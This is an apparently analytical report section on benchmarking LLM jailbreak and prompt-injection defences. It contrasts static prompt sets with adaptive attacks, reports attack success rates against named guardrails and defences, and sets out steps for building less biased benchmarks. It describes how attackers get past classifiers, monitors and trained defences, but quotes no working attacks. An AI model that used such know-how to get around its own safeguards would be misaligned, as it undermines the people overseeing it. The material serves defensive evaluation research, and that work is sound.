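*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guardrails on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%, and Young reports a substantial drop for every guardrail. However, about 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A guardrail that rarely flags anything gets the harmless prompts right, so it will seem to do much better on the public set.

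Young's overall figures allow a fairer comparison. The last two columns below are calculated for the harmful prompts alone. They are ranges because the published accuracy also includes the results for the ten new harmless prompts.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Detection rate, public | Detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
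| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop remains very large for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, but it mostly disappears for ShieldGemma and disappears entirely for LlamaGuard, which performs about equally poorly on both sets.

Even the large drops may not come from contamination. If memorisation alone explained Qwen3Guard's result, the model would have to have memorised roughly 85% of the public harmful prompts. It may instead have learned their style, or the new prompts may be harder. Young wrote them to look like ordinary business or research requests, and some of the labels are debatable. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, which many people would consider harmless. Young accepts that the results can't prove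 contamination.

New prompts aren't always harder, either. For *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) had a language model generate 50 test prompts. An early version of their detector had an F1 score of 0.87 on these and 0.67 on 200 public prompts from JailbreakBench. Since half of the public prompts are harmless, flagging every one would also have scored 0.67. The researchers had used the 50 generated prompts to guide the detector's development, so by then these were no longer a new test for it, only for other people's detectors.

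## Fixed prompts compared with attackers who respond to the defence

A detector can't have memorised prompts written after its training, but a benchmark of such prompts is still static if the testers fix them before running the defence. It measures whether the defence stops those prompts, not how it handles an adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises the prompt in response to the defence, for example after seeing a refusal.

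The success probability defined earlier, Pr[ *s*(*L*(τ(*P*)); *P*) = 1 ], describes a static benchmark if every system *L* gets the same prompt τ(*P*) for a seed goal *P*. In an adaptive test the prompt depends on the system:

Pr[ *s*(*L*(τ_L(*P*)); *P*) = 1 ],

where τ_L(*P*) is the prompt that a particular attacker ends up with after a certain number of tries on *L*. The attacker's skill and budget are therefore part of what the test measures.

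Suppose defences A and B score the same on a static benchmark because both block the same 95 of 100 prompts. An attacker then rewords each blocked prompt up to 20 times. If each rewording has a 1% chance of getting past A and a 10% chance of getting past B, and the tries are independent, the attacker's overall success rate rises from 5% to about 22% against A and about 88% against B.

### Seven defences under both kinds of test

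*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does tasks such as banking and travel planning with simulated tools, while some of the data it reads contains an injected instruction. The static test had 420 cases and five families of fixed attacks. In the adaptive test, six attack programs revised their injections based on the agent's visible behaviour. Because this is resource-intensive, the adaptive test used only 40 cases per model, ten from each of AgentDojo's four environments.

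Of the seven defences, Spotlighting marks the retrieved text as data, and Sandwiching surrounds it with reminders of the user's task. PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers that screen the text. DataSentinel and MELON run a hidden check for signs that the text has changed the model's behaviour. Meta SecAlign trains the model to ignore injected instructions. He and colleagues also tested their own defence, RETA, which trains the agent to check each action against the user's task. The table gives attack success rates in per cent on the open model Qwen3-4B.

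| Defence | Static, average | Static, worst attack | Adaptive, average | Adaptive, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 46.2 | 32.1 | 57.5 |
| Spotlighting | 29.1 | 45.7 | 28.3 | 52.5 |
| Sandwiching | 17.1 | 25.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 |
| PromptGuard | 10.3 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 57.5 |
| PIGuard | 3.3 | 5.7 | 33.8 | 50.0 |
| DataSentinel | 23.4 | 33.6 | 27.9 | 50.0 |
| MELON | 3.9 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 |
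| Meta SecAlign | 3.5 | 4.5 | 12.5 | 25.0 |
| RETA | 2.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 7.5 |

Of the seven existing defences, PIGuard has the lowest average attack success rate in the static test and the highest in the adaptive one. Sandwiching moves from fifth place to second. According to the paper's summary, PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign have low static rates but reach "up to 50.0%" under adaptive attack. Only PIGuard reaches 50%, while the other two reach 30% and 25%.

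The comparison changes the cases as well as the attacks. He et al. chose the 40 cases from those in which at least one simple fixed attack had worked on the undefended model. They report no static results for these 40 cases alone, so some of the increase may come from the selection. The undefended model serves as a rough control. Its worst rate rose by 11 points between the two tests, while the average worst rate of the seven defences rose by 20, from 21.7% to 41.8%. About half of the average increase could therefore be unrelated to the defences.

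That can't explain PIGuard's increase of 44 points. On the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, PIGuard's worst rate rose from 3% to 35%, the same as the worst rate with no defence. Sandwiching's worst rate rose by only two points on Qwen and not at all on Llama, so its static score, though mediocre, was apparently accurate.

With 40 cases, each success adds 2.5 points, and the 95% interval around PIGuard's 50% runs from about 35% to 65%. These results are enough to conclude that PIGuard's static score was misleading, but not to tell whether PIGuard gives any protection against an adaptive attacker.

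The figures for RETA warrant more caution because He and colleagues designed it, chose the attacks and ran the competing defences. The table also leaves out how often the agent completed the user's task. With RETA on Qwen, it did so in 55.8% of the adaptive tests, the lowest share of any defence and well below Meta SecAlign's 69.2%. With RETA on Llama, it did so in 49.2%, the highest share of any defence.

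*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows the same general pattern. It reports attack success rates above 90% against most of 12 published defences, whereas the original papers for most of the 12 had reported rates near zero.

### New attacks for one model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute at NIST (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), describes a cleaner experiment. It used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor. Red-teamers from the US institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this version, using a random subset of the user tasks in one environment, and scored the attacks on tasks they had held out. The strongest attack supplied with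 AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

Holding out tasks rules out the explanation that the red-teamers had tuned each attack to the case on which they scored it. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments. But the experiment covers only one model, so it doesn't show whether another model would have held up better against the same effort. The new attacks were also fixed by the time of scoring, so they would be another static set if used to test the next version of Claude.

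The institute also repeated the attacks on five injected tasks 25 times each, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. That increase comes from making more attempts, without adapting the attacks.

### Live participants

The *LLMail-Inject* results given earlier, such as the 32% success rate against Meta SecAlign, are static because they came from replaying old attacks. In the challenge itself, 839 participants tried to make an email assistant send an unauthorised message. The challenge was adaptive because they knew which defences they faced, saw which steps of each attempt had worked, and could try again without penalty.

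Fewer than 1% of the about 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded from start to finish, but most submissions were steps in a search for a working attack. The organisers therefore also measured what share of the teams that tried eventually succeeded. In the scenario where teams had to make the assistant leak a figure from another email, with GPT-4o-mini as the model, 60% of teams beat a text classifier, 32% beat a language model acting as a detector (the "LLM judge"), and 17% beat all the defences combined.

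Successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions to get past the classifier and 506 to get past the LLM judge. These averages exclude teams that gave up, and the number of submissions varied greatly between teams.

The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase. Afterwards they tested the same detectors on the attacks from each phase that had triggered the assistant's email tool. One of them, TaskTracker, reads a model's activations for signs that the model has drifted from the user's task. The table gives the detection rates.

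| Detector | First-phase attacks | Second-phase attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker, using Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The second-phase attacks were harder for the text classifier but easier for TaskTracker, which overtook the LLM judge. Revising attacks in response to one set of defences therefore changes the mixture of attacks rather than simply making them stronger, and the new mixture may be easier or harder for a detector outside the original contest. The organisers also changed the scenarios and added a blocklist for variants of old attacks, among other changes, so they can't tell which change had which effect.

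Nobody in the second phase beat GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were combined. That is encouraging, but the phase drew only a quarter as many submissions as the first, so less effort could partly explain the result.

Another weakness of using public competitions to rank systems is that participants choose their own targets. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts on 13 frontier models by over 400 people, who found at least one successful attack on every model. A worst-case score would therefore tie all 13 models. Success rates differed sharply between models, but a raw rate also depends on how long people practised on each one.

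### An adaptive attack is one more generator

An attack program that responds to the defence still has its own search method and style. A benchmark that uses only one such program therefore has the same risk of bias as a fixed set made only of GCG prompts.

In the results of He and colleagues, which defence did better depended on the attack. Under TAP, the attack success rate on Qwen was 7.5% against DataSentinel and 27.5% against MELON. Under a genetic search, which varies the most promising injections, the rate was 50% against DataSentinel and 30% against MELON. Under AutoInject, which trains an attacker model by trial and error, it was 42.5% against DataSentinel and 17.5% against MELON. A tester who used only TAP would have recommended DataSentinel, but using either of the other attacks alone would have led them to recommend MELON. Each gap between the defences amounts to eight or ten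 cases out of 40, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

The programs also had different budgets, with up to 200 attempts per case for the genetic search, 260 for AutoInject and 80 for each of two others. The two with the larger budgets had the highest success rates on undefended Qwen, so the comparison can't show whether they did better because of their search methods or because they were allowed more attempts.

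An adaptive attack is not always stronger than a fixed one. Under the selection rule, at least one of six simple fixed attacks had worked on each of the 40 cases with no defence. The best adaptive program succeeded on only 57.5% of these cases, and the weakest on 17.5%. The programs evidently failed to find attacks that were available as ready-made templates.

He and colleagues also found that an attacker trained only to succeed tends to repeat itself. In a pilot experiment, they trained Qwen on injections from RL-Hammer, another program that learns by trial and error, most of whose injections followed two templates. The training helped on the whole, but unevenly. The success rate of one family of unfamiliar attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, but the average over the five held-out static families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of the genetic search fell from 57.5% to 40%. The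 paper's conclusion that the training failed to improve robustness to unfamiliar attacks therefore goes too far.

Running several adaptive programs makes the result depend less on any one of them, provided that the score combines them sensibly. He and colleagues emphasise that no single attack succeeded more than 10% of the time against RETA, but an attacker can try all six. On Qwen, the six programs had seven successes between them. At least one program therefore succeeded on between 7.5% of cases, if the successes overlapped as much as possible, and 17.5%, if each fell on a different case. The same calculation for Meta SecAlign gives between 25% and 75%, so RETA would still be the stronger defence on Qwen.

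### The precedent in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers had this argument several years earlier. In their work, an attacker makes a small change to an image, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under any change within that limit. Nobody can calculate it exactly for large models, so researchers run attacks and measure the classifier's accuracy under each one. Each result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so a weak attack makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

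*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. Three use the classifier's gradients in different ways, and the fourth only queries the classifier. None of them needs tuning for each defence. Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but two. For 13 models, the drop exceeded 10%. They offered AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible attack.

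AutoAttack uses the same attack programs on every model, but each program searches for new changes to the images each time. Each later program runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Testing with a stored list of jailbreak prompts involves no such search. The closest equivalent in text is a benchmark like HarmBench, which runs most of its attack programs from scratch on each model.

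*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It lists each defence's robust accuracy under AutoAttack beside the lowest robust accuracy found by any known evaluation, including attacks designed for that defence. It also flags entries where AutoAttack may be unreliable. For the three leading entries shown in the paper, the two figures differ by at most 0.06 percentage points, so a standard test can come very close to the best known attack.

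This agreement depends partly on the entry rules. RobustBench excludes defences that give no useful gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation for each input, because such designs often disable the standard attacks without making the model more robust. It also tests each model against the kind of change its developers trained it to resist. High scores are therefore weak evidence of robustness to unforeseen attacks, such as changes to colours or geometry, as the losses recorded in *MultiRobustBench* show.

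Even a mixed set of attacks can share a weakness. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that AutoAttack's altered images are easy to detect, and that other attacks do better against a simple defence. GCG's prompts are similarly easy to detect with perplexity filters. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a way to assemble the set of attacks automatically, but it still draws on existing attacks.

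Several of these practices transfer to text easily. Testers can combine attacks that work differently, count the defence as having failed on a goal if any of them succeeds, and publish the best known result beside the standard one. The precision of the image benchmarks is harder to copy. Text has no agreed limit on how far an attacker may change a prompt, and a judge has to decide whether the attack worked, whereas a wrong image label is obvious. Gradient search over text is also slow and needs access to the model's weights. RobustBench's entry rules would exclude SmoothLLM, because it changes prompts at random, and many ordinary chatbots, because they sample their answers.

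### What each kind of test is good for

The best argument for static sets is that they test every defence on the same prompts, so a luckier search can't explain a difference in scores. Other researchers can rerun the test to check the result, and developers can use it to see whether an update has made their defence worse. Static tests also need fewer runs of the agent. He and colleagues' static test needed 2,100 runs per defence, while the genetic search alone could use up to 8,000 to produce results for just 40 cases. A bad static result is also enough to show that a defence is weak, without an adaptive attack. For example, one fixed attack succeeded 46% of the time against Spotlighting.

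Adaptive tests matter most when a defence has done well against static prompts. They more closely resemble a determined attacker, who changes approach when a tactic fails, as the human red-teamers did in Li and colleagues' multi-turn study. A high attack success rate in such a test reveals a real weakness, but a low one could mean either that the defence is robust or that the search was poor. On Qwen, successful attacks on RETA took a median of 19 iterations, compared with 11 for Meta SecAlign. This suggests that RETA is harder to beat, but the median comes from only seven successes, and what counts as an iteration differs between programs.

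Adaptive results also depend on who runs the test. Developers have less reason to search hard for weaknesses in their own defence than in a competitor's, and He and colleagues tested both. Using the same six programs on every defence limits this problem. But the paper assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works, while giving the genetic search a description of only what an outsider can observe, so the search adapted to each defence's behaviour, not its design. Someone who studied RETA and built an attack specifically for it might do better than 7.5%, and the same is true of the other seven defences.

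## How to build a benchmark that does not favour one generator

Every set of adversarial prompts weights its sources in some way, so none is neutral. But builders can choose the weights deliberately, keep one generator from dominating, and publish enough for readers to see how much the ranking of defences depends on each source. The steps below are for a set of stored prompts, but most also apply to an adaptive test, where builders choose attack programs instead of finished prompts.

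### Ten steps and the reasons for them

1. State the claim that the score should support. Expected traffic, unfamiliar attacks and determined attackers each call for a different way of combining the sources, and builders who choose one after seeing the results can pick the winner.

2. List the attack families and sample several generators from each. A family is a group of sources that work alike, such as token-level optimisers or attacker models that rewrite the request. With several generators per family, builders can tell whether a weakness concerns the whole family or one program. They should average within each family before averaging across families, or a family with seven programs will count seven times.

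3. Cross every source with the same seed goals. If the optimiser gets requests about fraud and the red-teamers get requests about explosives, nobody can tell whether a difference in scores comes from the wording or the topic.

4. Use several source models, some of them defended. An attack developed on an undefended model has had no need to get past a classifier. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, according to NIST, attacks developed against robust models were particularly likely to transfer to weaker ones, but not the other way around. Builders should also keep a random sample of the prompts that failed, so that the set doesn't consist only of one model's weaknesses.

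5. Cap the prompts per template and remove near-duplicates. A template with 500 requests inserted adds little information, for the reasons given in the discussion of clustering, but it still gets 500 votes in an average over prompts. It helps to compare the wordings with the seed goal taken out, because two attacks on the same goal can look alike even if their methods differ.

6. Match the harmless prompts by style. The simplest way is to run harmless requests through the same sources. A detector that recognises only the wrapping will then flag both kinds. In FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues give every adversarial prompt a harmless counterpart. Ordinary traffic belongs in a separate set with its own false-positive rate.

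7. Hold out whole generator families. If developers may tune a defence on part of the benchmark, the rest should contain families that they haven't seen. Leaving out a dataset, as in LODO, can leave prompts from the same generator on both sides.

8. Fix the budgets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers got past the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would have succeeded more than 99% of the time. Some targets must therefore be much harder than others, and a score for one attempt can't predict the score for 100.

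9. Publish the scores by source, with the number of prompts, the error margin and the false-positive rate for each. Readers with a different claim in mind can then apply their own weights.

10. Renew the prompts and keep some private. Developers will sooner or later train on anything public, and attackers drop methods that stop working.

### Does one source decide the ranking?

Suppose a benchmark draws on four sources, and three defences have these detection rates, in per cent, at the same false-positive rate.

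| Defence | Suffix optimiser | Model rewriter | Template library | Human writers | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 40 | 60 | 35 | 58.25 |
| B | 50 | 45 | 95 | 40 | 57.5 |
| C | 62 | 60 | 64 | 58 | 61 |

C ranks first. Builders can check how much that depends on any one source by leaving out each source in turn and averaging the other three.

| Source left out | A | B | C | Leader |
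|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix optimiser | 45.0 | 60.0 | 60.7 | C |
| Model rewriter | 64.3 | 61.7 | 61.3 | A |
| Template library | 57.7 | 45.0 | 60.0 | C |
| Human writers | 66.0 | 63.3 | 62.0 | A |

Without the rewriter or the human prompts, C falls from first place to last. A team that couldn't afford red-teamers would have recommended A. Because the result depends on these two sources, the builders have to justify including them. C's first place can still be right, since leaving out human attackers makes the test worse for most purposes.

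The weight given to each source can also change the ranking. If the other three sources share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes C once the optimiser supplies more than about 30% of the prompts, and B overtakes C once the template library supplies more than about 33%. Token-level optimisers make up 44% of HarmBench's list of methods, and with that share A would beat C by 68% to 61%.

C's 2.75-point lead over A on the equal-weight average could also be due to chance, because its standard error is about 3 points with 100 independent prompts per source. C's advantage on its worst source is more reliable. All three defences do worst on human prompts, where C detects 58%, B 40% and A 35%.

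The builders of this benchmark should print the whole first table. They should report that C has the highest average but no clear lead over A, and that C's weakest result is much better than the weakest results of the others. They should also report that A comes first if the test omits rewriters or people, or if optimisers get more than about 30% of the weight.

The same check works on published results. In the Vicuna table from Wang and colleagues, WildGuard on input has an average attack success rate of 18.6% over the nine sources, and SelfDefend has 20.0%. Leaving out LLM-Fuzzer reverses their order, with averages of 20.8% and 19.9%, though gaps this small mean little. GuardReasoner on input has the lowest average whichever source is left out, which is a good reason to trust its first place. Builders should also leave out whole families of related sources, since removing PAIR may change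 little if TAP remains.

### The same requests in every wrapper

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 detectors and filters from 17 developers, and its jailbreak set comes close to the full crossing in step 3. The set is built from 720 plain requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless. Each request was turned into nine versions, one for each of eight techniques and a ninth that used one of five psychological techniques. This produced 6,406 prompts, 74 fewer than a complete set, because some translations into rare languages failed the quality check. The topics are almost identical across the nine versions, so a low detection rate for one version is probably due to the technique rather than the topic.

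The harmless requests went through the same wrappers. Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, had the highest average detection rate over four jailbreak datasets, 95.3%, but it also flagged 81.9% of these harmless prompts. The median false-positive rate was 50.4% for specialised detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose language models that Waibl and colleagues had prompted to look for harm.

These false-positive rates depend on how the benchmark labels a harmless request in a jailbreak wrapper. Waibl and colleagues label it harmless because they are testing for harmful intent. A vendor whose product detects attempted jailbreaks could fairly object that a disguised request for a recipe is still an attempted jailbreak. Both definitions are reasonable, but they produce different rankings, so the builders need to choose one when they state their claim.

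Equal-sized slots also weight the categories unequally. Six of the nine slots are for obfuscation, such as encodings and text drawn in characters, so it supplies two-thirds of the prompts. The five psychological techniques, including role-play and appeals to authority, together supply only 11%, because language models have to write those prompts, which costs more. Averaging the results within each category, then across the three categories, would give each a third of the weight.

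BET, a second dataset in the same benchmark, by contrast applies 843 combinations of techniques to only ten harmful requests and one harmless one. Its false-positive rate therefore measures how often detectors flag a single harmless sentence when it is presented in hundreds of different ways. Even so, Prompt Guard 2's average false-positive rate is above 25% only because of BET.

In an early run, a small Mistral model detected about 97% of the harmful requests and won by a wide margin. An uncensored Mistral model had generated 380 of the 1,100 requests. Waibl and colleagues suspected that the winner was recognising the style of a related model, so they had a model outside the test paraphrase those 380. The winner's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed materially. That 3-point fall across all 1,100 requests amounts to roughly 9 points on the paraphrased ones.

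If the paraphrases had just been harder, the other systems should have done worse too, so the most likely explanation is a shared style. But Waibl and colleagues didn't test for the style directly, and they paraphrased only the plain requests and responses in their content-moderation sets. In the jailbreak set, one model, a variant of GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote the scenarios for all five psychological techniques, and those scenarios may still have its style.

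They also left out prompts from optimisers such as GCG and attacker models such as PAIR, apart from some typical patterns. Their reason is that such prompts are tied to the model used to develop them, so a detector's score partly reflects that model. Leaving them out avoids the tilt towards a source model but gives two families of prompts almost no weight. In the invented example, leaving out the rewriter was enough to change the winner. Using several source models would reduce the tilt while keeping both families.

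### Attacks assembled from parts

A list of finished prompts ties each attack to particular requests. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) instead represents each attack as a short program that transforms any request. Other researchers can then run any attack on any list of requests and see exactly how it changes the text.

Doumbouya and colleagues' benchmark has 83 entries: the unaltered request, 22 published attacks, and 60 new ones that a language model composed by learning from examples of successful attacks. The 60 are the ten best for each of six target models, so no single target model dominates. During the search, the program scored each new attack on only five requests. An attack that works half the time will succeed on all five about 3% of the time, so with thousands of candidates, some of the top scorers were probably lucky. The researchers then measured all 83 entries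 on 50 requests, which should remove most of that luck from the reported scores.

The attacks that worked best on one model were rarely as effective on the others. However, attacks transferred somewhat between OpenAI models and between Anthropic models, and most of the best attacks transferred well to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. A benchmark built on only one of the six models would therefore have been quite different.

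The remaining bias comes from the search itself, which used the 22 published attacks as its first examples. Doumbouya and colleagues acknowledge that these examples influenced its output. The program invented new encodings, for instance, but probably because the examples contained other encodings. The 60 new attacks are therefore related to the 22 old ones and can't be treated as an independent family.

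*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method on a larger scale. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, runs the leaderboard, which ranks the safeguards of commercial models. The team collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums. They adapted them rather than copying the prompts, because developers tend to patch widely shared wordings. The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations. A program drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. Both pools cover 23 core strategies about equally.

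Each combination ran on requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Timm and colleagues call a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one or more domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
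| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The raw counts understate the difference between the two sources because the expert pool was half the size of the random pool. An expert combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be a universal jailbreak on Grok, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini. The source also changed the apparent gap between the models. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini in the random pool, but only 1.7 times as many in the expert pool.

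The order of the models, however, stayed the same. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the success rates of the two pools had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that expertise makes attacks more effective against the same weak points that random search finds. The result is evidence that changing the source doesn't always change the ranking. But both pools draw on the same 67 techniques, so we can infer little from their agreement about attacks that use other techniques.

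Adding the two pools together hides the difference between them. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), gives totals of 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. The red-teamer supplied a third of the attacks but 86% of the universal jailbreaks for Grok and 93% of those for Gemini.

The leaderboard also gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. These estimates come from the random pool alone and assume the attacker has FAR.AI's tools. For the other two models, the press release puts the cost above $14,200. That figure is a lower bound based on a search that found nothing, so a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it.

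The automated judge misses more successful jailbreaks in biology than in cyber, which biases comparisons between the two domains. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, it had a false-positive rate of 2.3% but missed 24% of the real successes overall, with miss rates of 33% in biology and 11% in cyber. A combination that succeeds on exactly 75% of the biological requests will therefore probably be scored below the threshold. Timm and colleagues found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The model may well have improved, but a count of zero is weaker evidence of improvement in biology than it would be in cyber.

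The design mainly removes the advantage models get from having been patched against famous prompts, and the bias that comes from tuning attacks on one of the models under test. Because it leaves out every attack that adapts to its target, it can't distinguish between the two strongest models. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore describes the result as a floor and not a certificate of safety.

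### A supply of new attacks

In 2024, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues, in *BELLS*, proposed a benchmark with three groups of tests. Established tests would reuse existing datasets of well-known failures. Emerging tests would be small sets on new kinds of failure, taken from recent papers, forums and vulnerability reports, to estimate how a defence copes with problems its developers hadn't thought of. The third group would cover future systems such as teams of AI agents. The benchmark would keep adding new tests and move older ones into the established group.

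This plan directly addresses the advantage of defences that fit last year's generators, but Dorn and colleagues built only one of the tests. That test has 200 records of an agent playing text adventure games. In half of them the agent was told to behave ethically, and in the other half to do as much wrong as possible. Both halves use the same games and kind of agent, so a detector can't succeed by recognising the dataset, though it could still learn the style that one particular instruction produces. After 80 steps, a simple baseline reached an average precision of about 0.97, where 1 is perfect.

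Public competitions are a practical way to get new attacks regularly. *Security challenges in AI agent deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a competition that tested 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Participants submitted 1.8 million prompt injections, more than 60,000 of which succeeded, and the researchers selected some of the strongest for a benchmark.

Gray Swan, the firm behind several such contests, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. According to Gray Swan (2026), the tracker has 17 benchmarks and draws on automated testing and a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers. The regular contests help the firm spot new techniques. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron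 3.5 Super VL.

Contest prompts come from thousands of people, so no single program's style should dominate, and new contests keep the prompts current. But contestants copy attacks that work. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, describes a recent trend towards long passages that look like code, and a benchmark that uses prompts from contests held during such a trend will contain many of these. Choosing successful attacks also biases the benchmark against the models that contestants spent the most time on. A limit of 15 attacks makes the number of attempts explicit, but the scores aren't comparable with Gray Swan's earlier figures for one, ten and 100 attempts.

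Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models are in the ranking. The firm says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, which shows no sign of favouritism, but that benchmark isn't one of the 12 developed with Nvidia. The best protection would be for outsiders to repeat some of the tests.

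### What these precautions cost

Private prompts are harder to train on, but outsiders can't check them for mislabelled items or a lopsided mix of sources. Dorn and colleagues suggest keeping some emerging tests private and having independent parties run them, but they also criticise proprietary datasets because they think safeguards should be evaluated openly.

A reasonable compromise is to split the prompts at random into a public half and a private half, keeping all prompts from one template in the same half. The two halves should be about equally difficult. With 500 independent prompts in each half and a detection rate near 80%, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than 5 points, so a larger gap in favour of the public half suggests that the developers have trained on it. The maintainers can publish the mix of sources in the private half without releasing its prompts.

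Private prompts also become less private with use, because anyone who tests a closed model has to send them to the company that runs it. During the h4rm3l experiments, Anthropic noticed the repeated harmful content and added safety filters to the researchers' account, so the Claude scores in that benchmark aren't comparable with the others. FAR.AI shared the details of its jailbreaks with the developers before publication. This was responsible, but reusing the same attacks in a later round will partly test whether the developers patched them.

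Renewing the prompts solves that problem, but scores on old and new prompts aren't comparable. Builders can replace part of the set at a time and run the existing defences on both versions. Suppose a defence scores 80% on the old prompts and 70% on the new ones, and its successor scores 75% on the new ones. The successor has improved by 5 points, although a chart of published scores would show a fall from 80% to 75%. Subtracting the same 10 points from every other defence's old score would be a mistake, because new prompts can affect defences differently. In LLMail-Inject, the second phase's attacks were harder for one detector and easier for another. Builders therefore have to run each old defence again, which becomes impossible when a company withdraws a model.

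In a benchmark of fixed size, adding sources leaves fewer prompts for each, so the results for each source are less precise. With 2,000 independent prompts split evenly and a detection rate of 50%, the 95% interval for each source is about ±4 percentage points with four sources and ±10 with 20. Having more sources is still better for supporting a claim about unfamiliar attacks, but having fewer makes it easier to measure precisely how a defence does against each one. In the BELLS-O jailbreak set, each of the five psychological techniques has only about 144 prompts, of which about 20 are harmless. If a detector flags two of those 20, its false-positive rate on that technique could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%.

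Testing in stages can let a benchmark cover many attacks with fewer tests. Running all 1,500 of FAR.AI's combinations on 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million tests. Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, which took 240,000 tests, and continued only with those that succeeded on at least four of the eight. A combination that the judge would score at 75% in the long run has a 97% chance of passing that first stage, so the screening loses few universal jailbreaks. It measures weaker attacks less precisely, because a combination that succeeds on a quarter of requests usually drops out after eight tries. A model vulnerable to many such attacks can therefore look as safe, when counting universal jailbreaks, as one that resists them all.
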